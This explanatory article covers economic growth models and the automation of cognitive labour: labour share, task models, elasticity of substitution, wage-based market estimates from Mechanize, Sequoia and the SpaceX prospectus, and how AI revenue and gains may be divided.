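# Economic growth models and the automation of cognitive labour

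## Labour income, tasks and growth: the basic concepts

Economic growth models are mathematical accounts of how a country's output changes as its people work, save, build machines and invent things. Economists developed the standard ones in the 1950s, with factories in mind, and now use their successors to study artificial intelligence. They ask how much it would be worth, and how fast the economy would grow, if machines could do most of the thinking that employers now pay people to do. The answers depend on a few quantities that government statisticians already measure, and on describing work as a collection of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can perform.

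### Output and the 2 percent baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only finished goods count because the price of a loaf already includes the price of the flour. Real GDP removes the effect of rising prices, and dividing it by the population gives a common measure of average income. Spending on output becomes someone's income, so adding up incomes gives nearly the same total, called gross domestic income.

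Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years and shows average income per person staying close to a 2.0 percent trend since the 1880s. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold in 150. At 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it would double in under three years.

Growth varies much more from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. These figures measure total output, not output per person, and convert three months' growth to an annual rate, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

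The 2 percent growth rate already includes the effects of new technology. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived while growth stayed at about that pace, and Jones raises the possibility that they kept it from slowing. If so, AI would have to do more than those technologies did to lift growth above 2 percent.

### The wage bill and the labour share

The wage bill is everything that employers pay workers in a year, including benefits where the data source counts them. Worldwide, it totals tens of trillions of dollars. The labour share is the wage bill divided by national income. If a country earns 100 and its workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 percent. Most of the other 40 goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and land.

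The measured labour share depends on what one counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the early 1950s it was 65 percent, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The series covers nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, and excludes general government, non-profit institutions and households. It counts employers' contributions to benefit plans as pay. For the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures to put pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

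Growth economists tend to use long-run averages of the labour share, which are higher than the latest readings. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 65 percent for US private business, the average from 1950 to 2023. A round 60 percent lies between that average and the latest readings and is close enough for rough calculations, but using it when the true share is 50 percent overstates the wage bill by a fifth.

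### Total factor productivity

Output can rise because people work more hours or because firms install more equipment. It can also rise because the same hours and equipment yield more, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures that last kind of gain. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth of labour) − (capital share × growth of capital)

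Suppose output rises by 3 percent in a year when hours worked rise by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent. With a labour share of 0.65 and a capital share of 0.35, the extra hours account for 0.65 points of growth and the extra capital for 1.05. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that workers and owners of capital receive what their contribution adds to output. Where firms have a lot of market power, these weights are inaccurate.

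For US private business, Jones and Tonetti report that total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Output per hour worked has grown faster, at 2.2 percent a year in nonfarm business since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the gap exists because workers now have more equipment for each hour they work, which raises output per hour but is not counted in TFP. The difference matters for any forecast about AI. A company that doubles its output by buying twice as many servers and hiring twice as many people raises GDP without raising TFP.

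### Cognitive labour and human-level AI

Cognitive labour is work that consists mainly of handling information, such as the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. It excludes most of cooking, building and nursing. Jones notes that AI would also need advanced robots to do physical tasks. Many jobs combine cognitive and physical work, as when a nurse keeps records and lifts patients, so any count of cognitive workers is somewhat arbitrary.

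Human-level AI labour is AI that does the tasks of a job as well as a competent person, at no greater cost. That cost includes any human work needed to make the result usable. Suppose an AI system reviews a contract for $5, but a lawyer must then spend $250 worth of time checking the review. If the lawyer would have done the whole job for $200, the system does not meet the definition, because using it costs $255.

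Firms also do not necessarily use AI for every task it can do. Researchers often report *exposure*, the share of tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. People in an occupation with high exposure can therefore go on working exactly as before. Price is one reason, and economists have modelled its effect.

### The task model

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira studied inventions that let producers use fewer workers but require more capital. Producers adopt them only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high enough to make the switch worthwhile. If a machine does a piece of work for 10 dollars, producers will buy it in a country where workers are paid 30 dollars for that work, but not in one where they are paid 4 dollars. Adoption then widens the productivity gap between the two countries, even though both had access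 to the same invention.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, built a framework that contains Zeira's model as a special case. In this framework, an economy produces output by combining many tasks, all of which people can do. Technology determines which tasks machines can do, and the relative prices of labour and capital determine which of those tasks machines actually do.

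Jones and Tonetti use a version in which either a worker or a machine can do any task, at different speeds, and the firm picks whichever costs less per unit of work. Automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital. An office that processes invoices shows how the switch comes about:

- A clerk earns 30 dollars an hour and processes 20 invoices in that time, at 1.50 dollars each.
- Software that costs 12 dollars an hour to run and handles 6 invoices an hour comes to 2 dollars each, so the clerk keeps the task.
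- When a better version handles 8 an hour, its cost falls to 1.50 dollars, and the firm can switch.
- When a later version handles 16 an hour, the cost is 75 cents.

When the firm switches from the clerk to software, it saves nothing at first because the two cost the same. It saves money later because the software keeps improving and the clerk would not have. Jones and Tonetti prove the general result that, as long as automation proceeds smoothly, moving a task to a machine adds nothing to TFP at that instant. TFP rises afterwards because the machine doing the task improves quickly. A machine that was already far cheaper than the worker when it was introduced would break the smoothness assumption and raise TFP immediately.

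Economists disagree about how to treat the list of tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new and more complex tasks keep replacing old ones, and people start with an advantage in the new ones. With the capital stock fixed, automation lowers the labour share and new tasks raise it, so the outcome for workers depends on which happens faster. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and let the methods change. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by satellite. This model is simpler, which they say is partly why they chose it, but it does not separately represent the arrival of new kinds of work.

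### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine performs a task, while augmentation means that a person uses a machine to perform it faster or better. Whether a change counts as one or the other often depends on how finely one divides the work. An accountant who gets a spreadsheet program finishes the monthly accounts sooner, which looks like augmentation. If one divides the job into tasks, however, the program has automated the arithmetic and the accountant still judges what to record. Jones and Tonetti treat computers this way, so a faster computer improves the machine's performance on the tasks it already does but doesn't make the person better at the others. The person's pay can still rise, because the remaining tasks become more valuable when the arithmetic is cheap.

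The simple task model also ignores the order in which work is done. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps. People can do a step by hand or with AI's help, or a firm can leave several consecutive steps entirely to AI. In this model, a firm does not always assign a step to whichever of the two has the comparative advantage in it. It may give AI a step that, judged on its own, a person should do, because AI already does the steps before and after it. This is a fair objection to the invoice example above, which priced a single task in isolation.

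### The elasticity of substitution

How far automation of some tasks raises total output depends on how well plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. Economists usually describe this with the constant-elasticity production function. For two tasks it is:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, and α₁ and α₂ are weights that add up to 1. Each additional task adds a term of the same form. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which means that if one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

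Suppose each task has a weight of one half. At σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the formula approaches a plain average, Y = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2, in which the tasks are perfect substitutes. Now suppose machines do more and more of task 1 while people keep doing 10 units of task 2.

| Task 1 (machines) | Task 2 (people) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output with perfect substitutes |
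|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 55 |
| no limit | 10 | approaches 20 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in task 1 less than doubles output, and no amount of task 1 can raise output above 20, because task 2 has become what economists call a weak link. That limit rises only when task 2 grows. If both tasks increase tenfold, output rises tenfold, whatever the value of σ.

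The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines how firms divide their spending between tasks. If machines halve the price of task 1 and σ is 0.5, firms use about 41 percent more of it relative to task 2. That is too little to offset the lower price, so task 1's share of spending falls from 50 percent to about 41 percent. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, all spending would move to task 1. Spending on computers has followed the pattern in the σ = 0.5 example. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, while computing power multiplied.

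Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, relying on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour as a whole. One survey of that literature argues for an average of 0.3, and recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be too high for σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. The studies capture both responses, whereas σ measures only substitution between tasks. A value below 1 is still an assumption that the task model does not require, and Acemoglu and Restrepo let σ take any positive value. The evidence for a low value is reasonably good but indirect. It comes from capital and labour in general, with no separate estimate for cognitive tasks.

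## Counting wages as a market

Businesses spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software tools, according to Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, in TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026). Some AI companies and their investors therefore now measure their market in wages. A firm that sells accounting software competes for its customers' software budgets, while a firm whose AI does the accounts competes for what those customers pay accountants. Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* makes the same case using the example of an AI accountant that would sell completed tax returns as a service, and it values the opportunity at $4.6 trillion.

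Figures of this kind are total addressable markets, which Wang and Seetharaman define in Reuters as the most revenue a company could earn if it won every customer in a market. The definition doesn't specify what the market includes, and the best-known AI estimates include quite different things.

A full top-down estimate multiplies four numbers:

market = wage bill × cognitive share of pay × part AI could do × price relative to the wage

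Most published figures use only the first one or two.

### The wage bill

The simplest estimate of the market for automating labour is the total pay of workers. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, launched Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. It planned to build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for AI systems, according to Website Planet. Besiroglu called the market potential "absurdly large" and, Fortune reported, cited the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn. Besiroglu put the worldwide total at about $60 trillion.

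The US number is easy to check roughly against GDP, which SpaceX S-1 Decoder's *How big is big?* (2026) gives as $28.9 trillion. At the conventional labour share of 60 percent, workers would receive $17.3 trillion, close to Besiroglu's total. The Commerce Department's latest share, 49.6 percent, implies only about $14.3 trillion. The self-employed can account for part of the gap, because statistics on employee pay leave out people such as a plumber who runs her own business.

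*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by capefearadvisors, cites a World Bank figure of about $115 trillion for global GDP. Sixty trillion dollars is 52 percent of that, which is a believable labour share. It is less believable as a budget that an AI company could compete for, because many more people in poorer countries farm or trade on their own account and have no employer who could stop paying them and buy software instead.

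### The cognitive share

Besiroglu later said that Mechanize was aiming at white-collar jobs rather than manual work that needs robots, according to dev.ua. But the $18 trillion figure includes the pay of cooks, roofers and truck drivers. Excluding their pay requires knowing what share of wages goes to cognitive work.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) class twelve of the 22 major occupational groups in US statistics as cognitive. These twelve groups employed 62.4 percent of US workers in 2025. The cognitive category is broad, covering teachers and also healthcare practitioners, a group that includes registered nurses, much of whose work is physical.

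Multiplying $18 trillion by 62.4 percent gives $11.2 trillion, but that step treats a share of jobs as if it were a share of pay. The two are equal only when cognitive workers and everyone else earn the same on average. If *e* is the cognitive share of employment and *r* is the average cognitive wage divided by the average wage of other workers, then:

cognitive share of pay = e × r / (e × r + 1 − e)

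With *e* at 0.624 and *r* at 1, the share of pay is also 62.4 percent. If cognitive workers earn one and a half times as much as others, it rises to 71 percent, and the $11.2 trillion becomes $12.8 trillion. Managers, engineers and lawyers earn more than most cleaners and kitchen staff, so *r* is probably above 1 and $11.2 trillion is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues take the same shortcut in their model, using 0.624 as the cognitive share of labour income too.

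Under the same list of occupations, cognitive work could make up half of labour income only if cognitive workers earned 40 percent less than everyone else. An estimate of one half therefore needs a narrower definition of cognitive work, such as one that leaves out nurses and shop assistants or counts tasks instead of whole jobs. That estimate would bring the total down to $9 trillion. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader can't compare them without knowing which definition each one uses.

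### The part AI could do, and its price

The third number is the share of cognitive work that AI could do, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for pay. Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for 2030, in which AI can affect 20, 30 or 50 percent of all work in the economy, equivalent to about 32, 48 or 80 percent of cognitive work. They call the scenarios assumptions and attach no probabilities to them. They chose the values from the range of other researchers' ratings of what AI could feasibly do.

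The fourth number is the price. An AI company that charges as much as the worker earned gives customers little reason to switch. TBPN Digest reports that Sierra, which Sequoia backs, charges $5 for each customer-support request its software resolves, about a quarter of the roughly $20 that a human agent costs. This is one price for one kind of task, and a seller of legal or medical work might charge a larger or smaller share of the human cost.

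With these numbers, a US estimate runs as follows:

- US workers earn $18 trillion a year.
- Cognitive occupations receive 62.4 percent of it, or $11.2 trillion, if average pay is equal.
- AI could do half of that work, for which employers now pay $5.6 trillion.
- AI companies charge a quarter of the human cost, so the market is $1.4 trillion.

The result is less than a tenth of the first line. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

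| Assumption changed | Wage bill ($ trillion) | Cognitive share of pay | Part AI could do | Price relative to wage | Market ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 62.4% | 50% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Narrower measure of pay | 14.3 | 62.4% | 50% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Cognitive work is half of pay | 18 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Cognitive workers earn 1.5 times as much | 18 | 71% | 50% | 25% | 1.6 |
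| AI could do all cognitive work | 18 | 62.4% | 100% | 25% | 2.8 |
| AI costs as much as the worker | 18 | 62.4% | 50% | 100% | 5.6 |
| All pay, all tasks, full price | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18 |

The assumed price of AI work changes the estimated size of the market by more than $4 trillion, while disputes about wage data and definitions change it by a few hundred billion dollars. Nobody knows what the price will be, because competition between AI companies could push it far below a quarter of the wage.

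All these figures also assume that every possible customer buys. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, firms in 2030 use AI for 40 percent of the work it can affect, and in 25 percent of those uses a person still does the job with AI's help. If AI companies earned the quarter price only on the fully automated part, the $1.4 trillion would fall to about $0.4 trillion.

### Sequoia's $10 trillion of services

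Sequoia Capital's own headline figure is larger, at $10 trillion for the US services industry. The figure appears in the title of a video by Konstantine Buhler that the firm published, "The $10 Trillion AI Revolution". To find the most promising parts of the industry, the firm sorted occupations by the number of workers times the median annual salary, according to an unsigned summary titled *Sequoia Capital*. Registered nursing, software development and legal services all had large totals. Timewell adds that the data came from the US Census Bureau and that several of these occupations are worth hundreds of billions of dollars each.

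This method errs in both directions. Multiplying the number of workers by their *median* salary usually understates what an occupation earns, because a few very high salaries raise the average above the median. If five lawyers earn $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $480,000, five times the median is $500,000, but their total pay is $900,000. The method also leaves out the benefits that employers pay. However, counting every nurse's full salary as a market for AI overstates that market, because the products Timewell describes for nursing handle patient interactions and medical records, and people still have to do tasks such as changing dressings.

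Sequoia also expects the market to grow. The unsigned summary compares AI with online software subscriptions, which took a growing share of the software market while that market grew from $350 billion to $650 billion. People often buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and some AI revenue will come from work that nobody pays for today, so total wages are not a strict upper limit on revenue. However, the software precedent is a guide to how much the services market could grow only if buyers respond to prices in a similar way.

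### The SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, acquired the AI developer xAI in early 2026. In May it filed a prospectus, which a company must give to investors before it sells shares to the public. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, SpaceX estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. Space accounts for $370 billion and internet and mobile connections for $1.6 trillion. The other $26.5 trillion is AI, made up of $2.4 trillion of infrastructure, $760 billion of consumer subscriptions, $600 billion of digital advertising and $22.7 trillion of "enterprise applications".

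That last item, $22.7 trillion, is four-fifths of the whole. It is an estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026 by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and four other countries founded in 2020. SpaceX did not use wage data, although it describes the products as tools that automate routine cognitive tasks and turn knowledge workers into managers of AI agents. The organization counts all economic activity that relies on digital technologies or that they significantly enhance or enable. As capefearadvisors reads it, this includes online shopping, streaming subscriptions, card payments and the whole telecommunications industry. The same analysis puts the market for business software at $1.1 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, so SpaceX's figure is 16 to 20 times larger.

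SpaceX's total also probably counts some spending twice, because the organization's definition of the digital economy already covers AI, cloud services and digital connectivity, and SpaceX adds AI infrastructure and broadband as separate items. SpaceX states in the filing that its global estimates exclude China and Russia, but the $22.7 trillion is the organization's figure for the whole digital economy, and SpaceX shows no deduction for either country.

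The three best-known figures, which commentators sometimes list together, measure different things. Mechanize counted everyone's pay, Sequoia counted an industry, and SpaceX counted any activity that depends on digital technology. Their similar size therefore doesn't mean that they confirm one another.

SpaceX, Sequoia and Mechanize also stood to benefit from a large number, which gave them reason to choose the widest defensible definition of the market, though this does not make their arithmetic wrong. SpaceX was offering about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in all, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) describes the company as marketing itself to buyers of those shares as an AI investment. Its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Sequoia owns stakes in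 companies that sell to the occupations whose market size it estimates, and Mechanize was a new firm introducing itself.

Regulators offer only a weak check on such estimates. Dorothy Lund, a professor of securities law at Columbia, told Axios (*SpaceX's galaxy math*, 2026) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission should in theory scrutinise exaggerated claims but was very unlikely to do so in this case. SpaceX protects itself by warning that its estimates may prove inaccurate. Market estimates in prospectuses have been poor predictors of what a company goes on to sell, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Axios cites the office-rental company WeWork, which claimed a $1.6 trillion market in a filing it later withdrew, and Amazon, whose 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion book trade.

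### Counting AI workers from computing power

A different method starts from the supply of computing power and asks how many workers it could stand in for:

AI workers = computing power in use ÷ computing power needed per worker-equivalent

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI that gets through as much work in a year as one full-time person. SpaceX's estimate for AI infrastructure supplies a recent figure for the top half of this fraction. The calculation has five steps:

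- The research organisation RAND projects that the world's data centres will demand 235 gigawatts of power in 2030.
- AI will use 70 percent of that, or about 165 gigawatts.
- Cooling and other overheads take some of the power, so SpaceX divides by 1.2. It then divides by 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Nvidia's H100, and arrives at 104 million chips.
- Each chip is busy 80 percent of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year.
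- At a rental price of $3.33 an hour, the chips earn about $2.4 trillion.

SpaceX's calculation ends with the rental market and does not count workers. Its weakest part is the price. Capefearadvisors points out that the hourly rental rate fell from about $8 in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025, and that SpaceX applies the 2025 price to 2030 capacity. At $1.75 an hour, the same chips would earn about $1.3 trillion.

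Converting chips into a number of workers requires another, much shakier assumption about how many chips match one person. The 104 million chips supply about 730 billion working hours a year, and a full-time person works around 2,000. If one chip does the work of one person while it runs, the chips amount to some 364 million workers. If it takes ten chips to match a person, the total drops to 36 million, and if one chip can do the work of ten people, it rises to 3.6 billion. There is no good way to choose among these estimates for cognitive work in general, because the computing needed depends on the task, the model and the number of failed attempts. Drafting an email takes very little computing, while an agent that works on a program for a day can use a great deal.

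The choice also affects cost. If a worker-equivalent needs ten chips, renting them alone costs $33 an hour, more than the $30 the clerk in the invoice example earned. At that cost, the system would not count as human-level AI labour, however many copies the world's data centres could hold. The calculation also treats all AI computing as available for customers' work, although companies use part of it to train new models. It assumes that 2030 chips will do no more per kilowatt than the H100, which probably makes the total too low.

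### What a wage total can establish

US employers already pay trillions of dollars a year in wages for cognitive work, so an AI company that can do some of it well doesn't have to persuade them that the work is worth paying for. This makes the wage bill a better starting point than SpaceX's digital economy, much of which is spending on phones, network connections and other things that AI would not replace.

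Total wages do not measure how much AI companies would earn. In the worked example, employers pay $5.6 trillion for the work and AI companies collect $1.4 trillion. The remaining $4.2 trillion may go to employers as profit or to their customers as lower prices.

The wage total is also not a gain in GDP. Suppose an insurer pays clerks $1 million to process claims and then buys the same service from an AI company for $250,000. The country still gets the same claims processed. GDP rises only if the clerks find other productive work, or if the insurer and its customers use the savings for something the economy could not have produced before.

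The total also gives no indication of whether or when AI will be able to do the work. In the early 1950s, the US labour share was higher than it is now, and someone selling the first commercial computers could have multiplied it by national income to claim an enormous market, even though those computers could do little of the work.

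## From wages replaced to revenue earned

The $1.4 trillion estimate in the worked example is based on the assumptions that AI companies charge a quarter of the human cost and that customers buy the same amount of work as before. AI companies would earn less if they charged a lower price and more if customers bought more work, so a dollar of replaced wages can become a few cents or several dollars of revenue.

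### Why prices fall toward cost

If a clerk processes invoices for $1.50 each and an AI system can do the work for 10 cents, a company with the only such system could charge $1.40 and offices would still switch. If a second company has an equally good system, it can offer $1.00, and the first can respond with 70 cents. Each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above 10 cents. The clerk's wage is therefore only an upper limit on the price, and competition determines how far below it the price falls.

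The price can't stay at 10 cents indefinitely, because developers also have to recover the cost of training their models. If they can't, some will stop investing, and those that remain can charge more. For now there are plenty of sellers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that Google's Neon model is taking market share and that Amazon has released an open model, Ergo. Other companies can run an open model on their own computers, so its developer has little control over what those companies charge for it.

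### How spending responds to a lower price

The price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε stays the same at every price, spending changes as follows:

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)

The table applies the formula to a 90 percent fall in price.

| ε | Amount of work bought | Total spending |
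|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% of the old level |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times the old level |

The $1.4 trillion estimate implicitly assumes that ε is 0. If the price were still a quarter of the wage, an elasticity of 0.5 would double the market to $2.8 trillion, and an elasticity of 1 would raise it to $5.6 trillion, equal to the wages replaced.

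Nobody has a good estimate of ε for cognitive work as a whole, and it must vary a lot between tasks. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap it is. By contrast, *AI Dark Output*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, describes the price of a literature review falling from $2,000 to $2, at which point people commission one before every project. Even so, a company that used to buy one review a year and now buys 200 spends only $400, a fifth of what it spent before, which implies an elasticity of about 0.77. It would need to buy 1,000 reviews to keep its spending level.

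SemiAnalysis also sees anecdotal signs that a large part of current AI spending pays for work that nobody bought at human wages, though it can't say how much. Such demand may not keep growing as prices fall. Graylin (2026) argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that demand for any resource eventually levels off, which would mean ε falls as AI gets cheaper.

### Computers as a precedent

Computing became vastly cheaper but remained a small part of the economy. Jones estimates that a person's pocket now holds 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of US GDP stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025. A modern phone does more arithmetic in a second than a clerk could do in a lifetime, so valuing that arithmetic at a clerk's wage would give an absurdly large estimate of the market for computing. Computer companies still grew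 because the economy grew and information technology's share of it held fairly steady.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, derive a similar rule for AI. They treat it as a kind of capital that firms rent and compare its income with that of workers:

AI income / labour income = constant × (wage / rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If AI's rental price falls by 90 percent while wages stay the same, AI's income relative to labour's falls to 32 percent of its old level at σ = 0.5 and rises to 3.2 times its old level at σ = 1.5. AI therefore takes a growing share of income only if firms can substitute it for workers fairly easily.

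Official statistics may not capture all the income that computing earns, which weakens the computer precedent. Bontadini and colleagues point out that firms increasingly rent software and computing power as cloud services. National accounts often treat those payments as running costs of the firms that use them, when part of the money pays for capital. AI could also differ from earlier computers by doing whole jobs that previously needed a person, which would raise σ.

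### When one supplier sets the price

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) drops the assumption of competition. In its model, a single foreign company supplies AI and charges each firm a fixed fee for access and another fee for use. Under most conditions, the supplier earns the most by raising its fees until firms are only just willing to adopt AI. If a government caps one of the fees, the supplier raises the other.

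Even a monopoly supplier of AI can't collect all the wages it replaces. In the simplest case, there is no access fee and firms need the same skilled staff with or without AI. The most the supplier can charge for usage is then what a firm would pay to employ the replaced workers, at the wages they would accept after other firms have laid off theirs. Suppose clerks earned $30 an hour before AI arrived, but will accept $20 once most offices have switched and many clerks are looking for work. An office can then hire a clerk for $20, so the AI company can charge no more than that for an hour's worth of clerical work. Market estimates that use today's wages leave out this fall in wages, so they are too high even for a monopolist.

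The assumption of a monopoly supplier looks more realistic for chips than for AI models, where several companies sell close substitutes. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies that develop leading models, and the firms that control phones and office software. They add that open models can hold prices down.

### Revenue so far

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, or a run rate, which extends sales over a short period to a full year. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's run rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

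EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculates this figure by annualising 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and that the company warns actual revenue may differ materially. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

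| Company | Latest quarter | Annualised revenue | Share of $60 trillion in world wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $50 billion | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $81 billion | 0.14% |
| Nvidia (quarter × 4) | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | 0.77% |

Adding up the three rows would count some money twice, because part of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing becomes Nvidia's revenue. The two developers together have annualised revenue of $131 billion, equal to about 0.2 percent of world wages. Some of that revenue comes from consumer subscriptions and new kinds of work, so the part that replaces wages is smaller.

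A small share today is a poor guide to its future size if revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $44 billion in May 2026, according to Graylin, and it nearly doubled again by the end of October. The company earned more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. The two developers' combined revenue would have to double between three and four times to reach $1.4 trillion, which would take about two years at Anthropic's recent pace. But OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth has slowed too.

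### Dividing the gain

Revenue also isn't the same as benefit, because developers pass much of it on to their suppliers. Suppose a firm used to pay $100 in wages for some work and now buys it from an AI developer for $25. The developer spends $18 on computing and $3 on its own staff and other costs. Supplying that computing uses $8 of electricity, materials and construction. The firm's rivals have also adopted AI, so it has to cut its prices by $60.

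| Group | Receives or saves | Pays out or passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $25 | $21 | $4 |
| Chip and data-centre owners | $18 | $8 | $10 |
| Firm using AI | $75 | $60 | $15 |
| Consumers | $60 | $0 | $60 |

These groups gain $89 in total, and the workers lose $100. The country is $89 better off if the workers find other jobs at the same pay, and $11 worse off if they find none.

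The numbers in this example are invented, but in 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of their innovations innovators have kept. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises the method. He measured profits above the normal return on investment and risk, and modelled them using the pace of innovation, the share of the benefit that innovators capture in the first year, and how fast competitors and expiring patents erode that share. For US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, the first-year share was about 7 percent, and it shrank by 20 percent a year.

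An innovator therefore keeps 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, 5.6 percent in the second and 4.5 percent in the third. Over all years, this adds up to about a third of a single year's benefit, though the innovation may save people money for decades. Nordhaus concluded that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total benefit. At that rate, replacing $5.6 trillion of wages would earn innovators about $120 billion in extra profit.

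The 2.2 percent figure averages very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more of the benefit from their inventions, while the inventors of better weather forecasts keep little of it. The data also end before today's largest technology companies reached their present size. Nordhaus's calculation for the dot-com boom is still a useful warning. Innovators would have had to keep about 90 percent of the benefit to justify the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of computer, software and telecommunications companies between 1995 and 2000. At historical rates, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

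So far in the AI boom, the biggest profits have gone to Nvidia, which makes the chips. It kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue as net income. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). EconoTimes adds that Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year from the end of September. Nvidia's lead may not last, because its customers are building data centres for demand they expect in later years, and its sales would fall if they stopped.

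There is less evidence on the firms that use AI. Graylin cites a Stanford study he co-wrote of AI projects at 51 companies. Where AI agents worked independently and passed only difficult cases to people, the median productivity gain was 71 percent. Graylin argues that these firms keep the gain at first but that competition later leads them to pass it on to consumers. Because the study selected successful projects, a typical firm probably gains less.

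### Gains that GDP misses

Most of the gain in the example went to consumers as lower prices, and GDP statistics can miss gains of this kind. The statistics work well for things that people can count. If the price of bread falls from $4 to 40 cents and people buy ten times as many loaves, spending on bread stays the same, but real GDP records ten times as much bread.

Legal advice has no standard unit to count, so statisticians estimate the amount of legal work by dividing what lawyers earn by an index of their prices. Suppose someone gets a simple will from an AI system for 50 cents instead of paying a lawyer $150. The person still has a will, but measured spending on legal services falls by $150. Real GDP would not fall if statisticians treated the AI's will as the same product at a lower price, but in practice the 50 cents goes to a technology company and the price index continues to track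 lawyers' prices.

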